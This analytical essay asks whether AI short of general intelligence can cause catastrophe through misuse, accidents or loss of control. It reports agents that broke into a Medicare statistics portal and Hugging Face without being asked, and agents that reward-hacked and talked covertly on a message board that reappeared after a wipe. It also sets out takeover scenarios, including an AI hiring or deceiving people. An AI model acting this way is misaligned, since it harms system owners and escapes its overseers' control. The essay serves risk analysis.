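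These decisions show only that the companies were uncertain whether the models were dangerous. The companies also made them in 2025, and models have become much more capable since. But the companies were worried about a narrow set of abilities, mainly expert knowledge of one field and the capacity to keep answering a beginner's questions. A model can have those abilities and still be unable to run a business, learn a new job or drive a car.

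Laboratory work takes equipment, materials and practical skill as well as knowledge of biology, and language models are weakest at physical tasks. This obstacle is perhaps the best reason to think that the limits of language models make misuse less dangerous. However, it protects us most from people who have no laboratory experience. Someone who has the practical skill but lacks some of the knowledge needs help that is closer to what language models are good at.

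LeCun responded in Seoul in October that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to a Korean news article, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). Fine-tuning does make misuse harder when a company runs the model on its own computers and can watch for abuse. But a user can train the refusals out of an open model, and the cyberattacks show that people with bad intentions already know where to find them.

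So step 3 fails for misuse. AGI would make an attacker's work easier, but it isn't necessary. The incidents of 2026 are much weaker evidence of how likely a mass-casualty attack is, since stealing data and killing many people require different skills and appeal to different people.

### Agents that broke into other people's systems

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Its task was to research medical spending, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. It had already failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

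The damage seems to have been slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information, deleted any data or kept its access to the server. But OpenAI took almost two months to record the incident, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and another month to email the agency responsible for the portal. The prime minister's office heard nine days after that. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

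The better-known incident came in July, when two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was evaluating both models, one of which was not yet public. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reports that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part but found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously". Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other*, reports that OpenAI later said its agent had breached other services as well.

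The agents in these incidents needed to be good at breaking into computers, persistent in pursuing a goal, and able to reach the internet, which together do not amount to general intelligence.

### LeCun's explanation

LeCun considers these incidents preventable and blames the companies' sandboxes, the closed environments in which they test agents. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly thinks that agents can be contained and that the technology is "completely in our control", according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026).

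OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), supports part of this. It discusses gaps in the safeguards on internal evaluations, which better engineering could close. It also discusses problems that a better sandbox would contain but not fix. These include misalignment, where a model pursues something its developers didn't intend, and reward hacking, where a model gets a good score in an unintended way. Some tasks were difficult and gave the agents no safe way to give up. The account also describes unauthorised communication through a message board, which reappeared after a wipe.

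LeCun's description of the Medicare agent as doing exactly what somebody had asked is also hard to accept. A person who asks an assistant to research medical spending assumes it won't break into a government server. The description is true only if the request consists of the goal without the limits that everybody assumes. LeCun has himself criticised language models because a prompt specifies their objective only weakly, and this incident is a good example. Geoffrey Hinton, who is much more worried, describes the agents in nearly the same way as LeCun. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," he says in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

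Sandboxes also mostly help with testing, because customers want agents that can read their email, spend their money and change their files. A company that fixes every leak in its test environment will still release agents to work without a sandbox.

Even if every incident is preventable, a company that runs agents billions of times may not prevent them all. Suppose it carries out 2 billion runs a year and one in 100 million does something seriously harmful, which makes 20 incidents a year. If the company then prevents 99 percent of them, it will still have one every five years on average. How much harm that incident does depends mostly on what the agent can reach and whether somebody notices in time.

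In Seoul, LeCun said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before he quit, has argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Both men are asking for standards, though Robinson seems to think the industry is much further from meeting them. Their comparisons also count against step 3, because jets and reactors can kill large numbers of people without having any intelligence.

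No accident with an AI agent has been anything like a reactor meltdown. One that severe could happen without general intelligence if an agent had access to something sufficiently dangerous. Limited intelligence may even make an accident more likely, as LeCun's own remark about acting without predicting the consequences suggests.

### Why taking control is harder

LeCun told the same audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world is science fiction, and that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. Step 3 is most convincing when it is about AI takeover. An AI that lacks an ability it needs can't count on a criminal to supply it, and a single lucky break-in would not give it lasting power.

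To keep control, a system would have to deal with people who notice what it is doing and respond. They could cut the power, disconnect networks or change their tactics, and each response would put the system in a situation its training may not have covered. It would have to pursue a plan for months or years, learning from what went wrong. It would also depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews that people now run. Byrnes's test for AI, which is to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, looks easy by comparison because a start-up does not face military opposition.

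Uneven abilities are a serious handicap in such a plan. Suppose a takeover has 50 steps, any failure exposes it, and the system always succeeds at 45 of them but has only a 20 percent chance at each of the other five. Its chance of completing the plan is

> 0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. A human criminal could do the five difficult steps personally, but an AI acting against everyone would have to find another way.

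Language models might improve steadily without becoming capable of a takeover. Chess programs keep getting stronger, but this doesn't make them any more able to seize power. The same could be true of language models if they keep getting better at mathematics and programming but never learn to cope with the unexpected over long periods. The comparison is imperfect, because writing software and talking to people are far more useful for gaining power than playing chess is.

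The Medicare incident fits this more reassuring view. The agent got in, took some files and, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not keep its access.

### How limited systems could add up

The one-in-3,000 calculation assumes that the AI gets one attempt and no help, and either assumption could be wrong. A failed step might look like an ordinary bug, or nobody might check it for two months. Thousands of copies of the AI could then try again, but this works only if people don't recognise the failure. One obvious attempt at a takeover would probably make every later attempt harder.

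An AI could also use people to supply the abilities it lacks. Dictators don't need to know how to run a power station, fly a fighter jet or write a tax code, because people who can do these things work for them. A persuasive AI with money could hire people who don't know what they are working for, or deceive people into helping. It would still need good enough judgement to choose and coordinate its helpers, which is part of the broad ability that sceptics say it lacks.

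People might also hand over control without any single system planning to take it. One specialised system might manage an electricity grid, while others trade shares, write most software and draft decisions for ministers. A person would supervise each system, but an official who approves a thousand recommendations a day isn't checking many of them, and after twenty years there might be nobody left who could run the grid by hand. If the systems then pursued goals that people didn't share, people would find it very difficult to take back control.

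This handover could go wrong for the AI systems too, because systems with different goals might obstruct each other and people would have years to notice and change course. The message board in OpenAI's account is some evidence that agents can coordinate without permission, but those agents did so during tests, on a far smaller scale than a society.

Hinton thinks an AI might turn against people even if nobody designed it to. It "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", he says, because people could be in the way of whatever goal it has. LeCun's example of an orangutan that is clever but has no wish to dominate doesn't rebut this, because an AI could form such a subgoal without wishing to dominate. However, Hinton's argument is about motive, and a system can have a motive for taking over without having the ability.

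Many limited systems might together make a capable one, which is a problem for the sceptic's argument. If a collection of language models and their tools can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can, it is a general intelligence, and step 1 is wrong. If it can't do that much but can still take control, step 3 is wrong. The sceptic has to argue that some particular missing ability, such as lasting learning, prevents both. That may be right, but it would then make more sense to watch for that ability than for AGI. A takeover would need a wide range of skills, but probably not a person's efficiency in learning them.

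Step 3 is therefore wrong about misuse and accidents, and plausible but disputed about loss of control. How much this changes a forecast depends on what the forecaster thinks of the other two steps. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that AI short of AGI causes or enables a catastrophe within ten years, an invented figure, and that this is independent of whether AGI arrives. For the forecaster who gives AGI a 20 percent chance in that time, the chance of one or the other is

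> 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24

or 24 percent, so she has only a little more to worry about than before. For a sceptic who gives AGI a 1 percent chance, the total rises from 1 percent to about 6. The people who are most confident that AGI is far away therefore have the most reason to examine step 3, because if they are right about AGI, nearly all the danger in the next ten years comes from systems that aren't generally intelligent.
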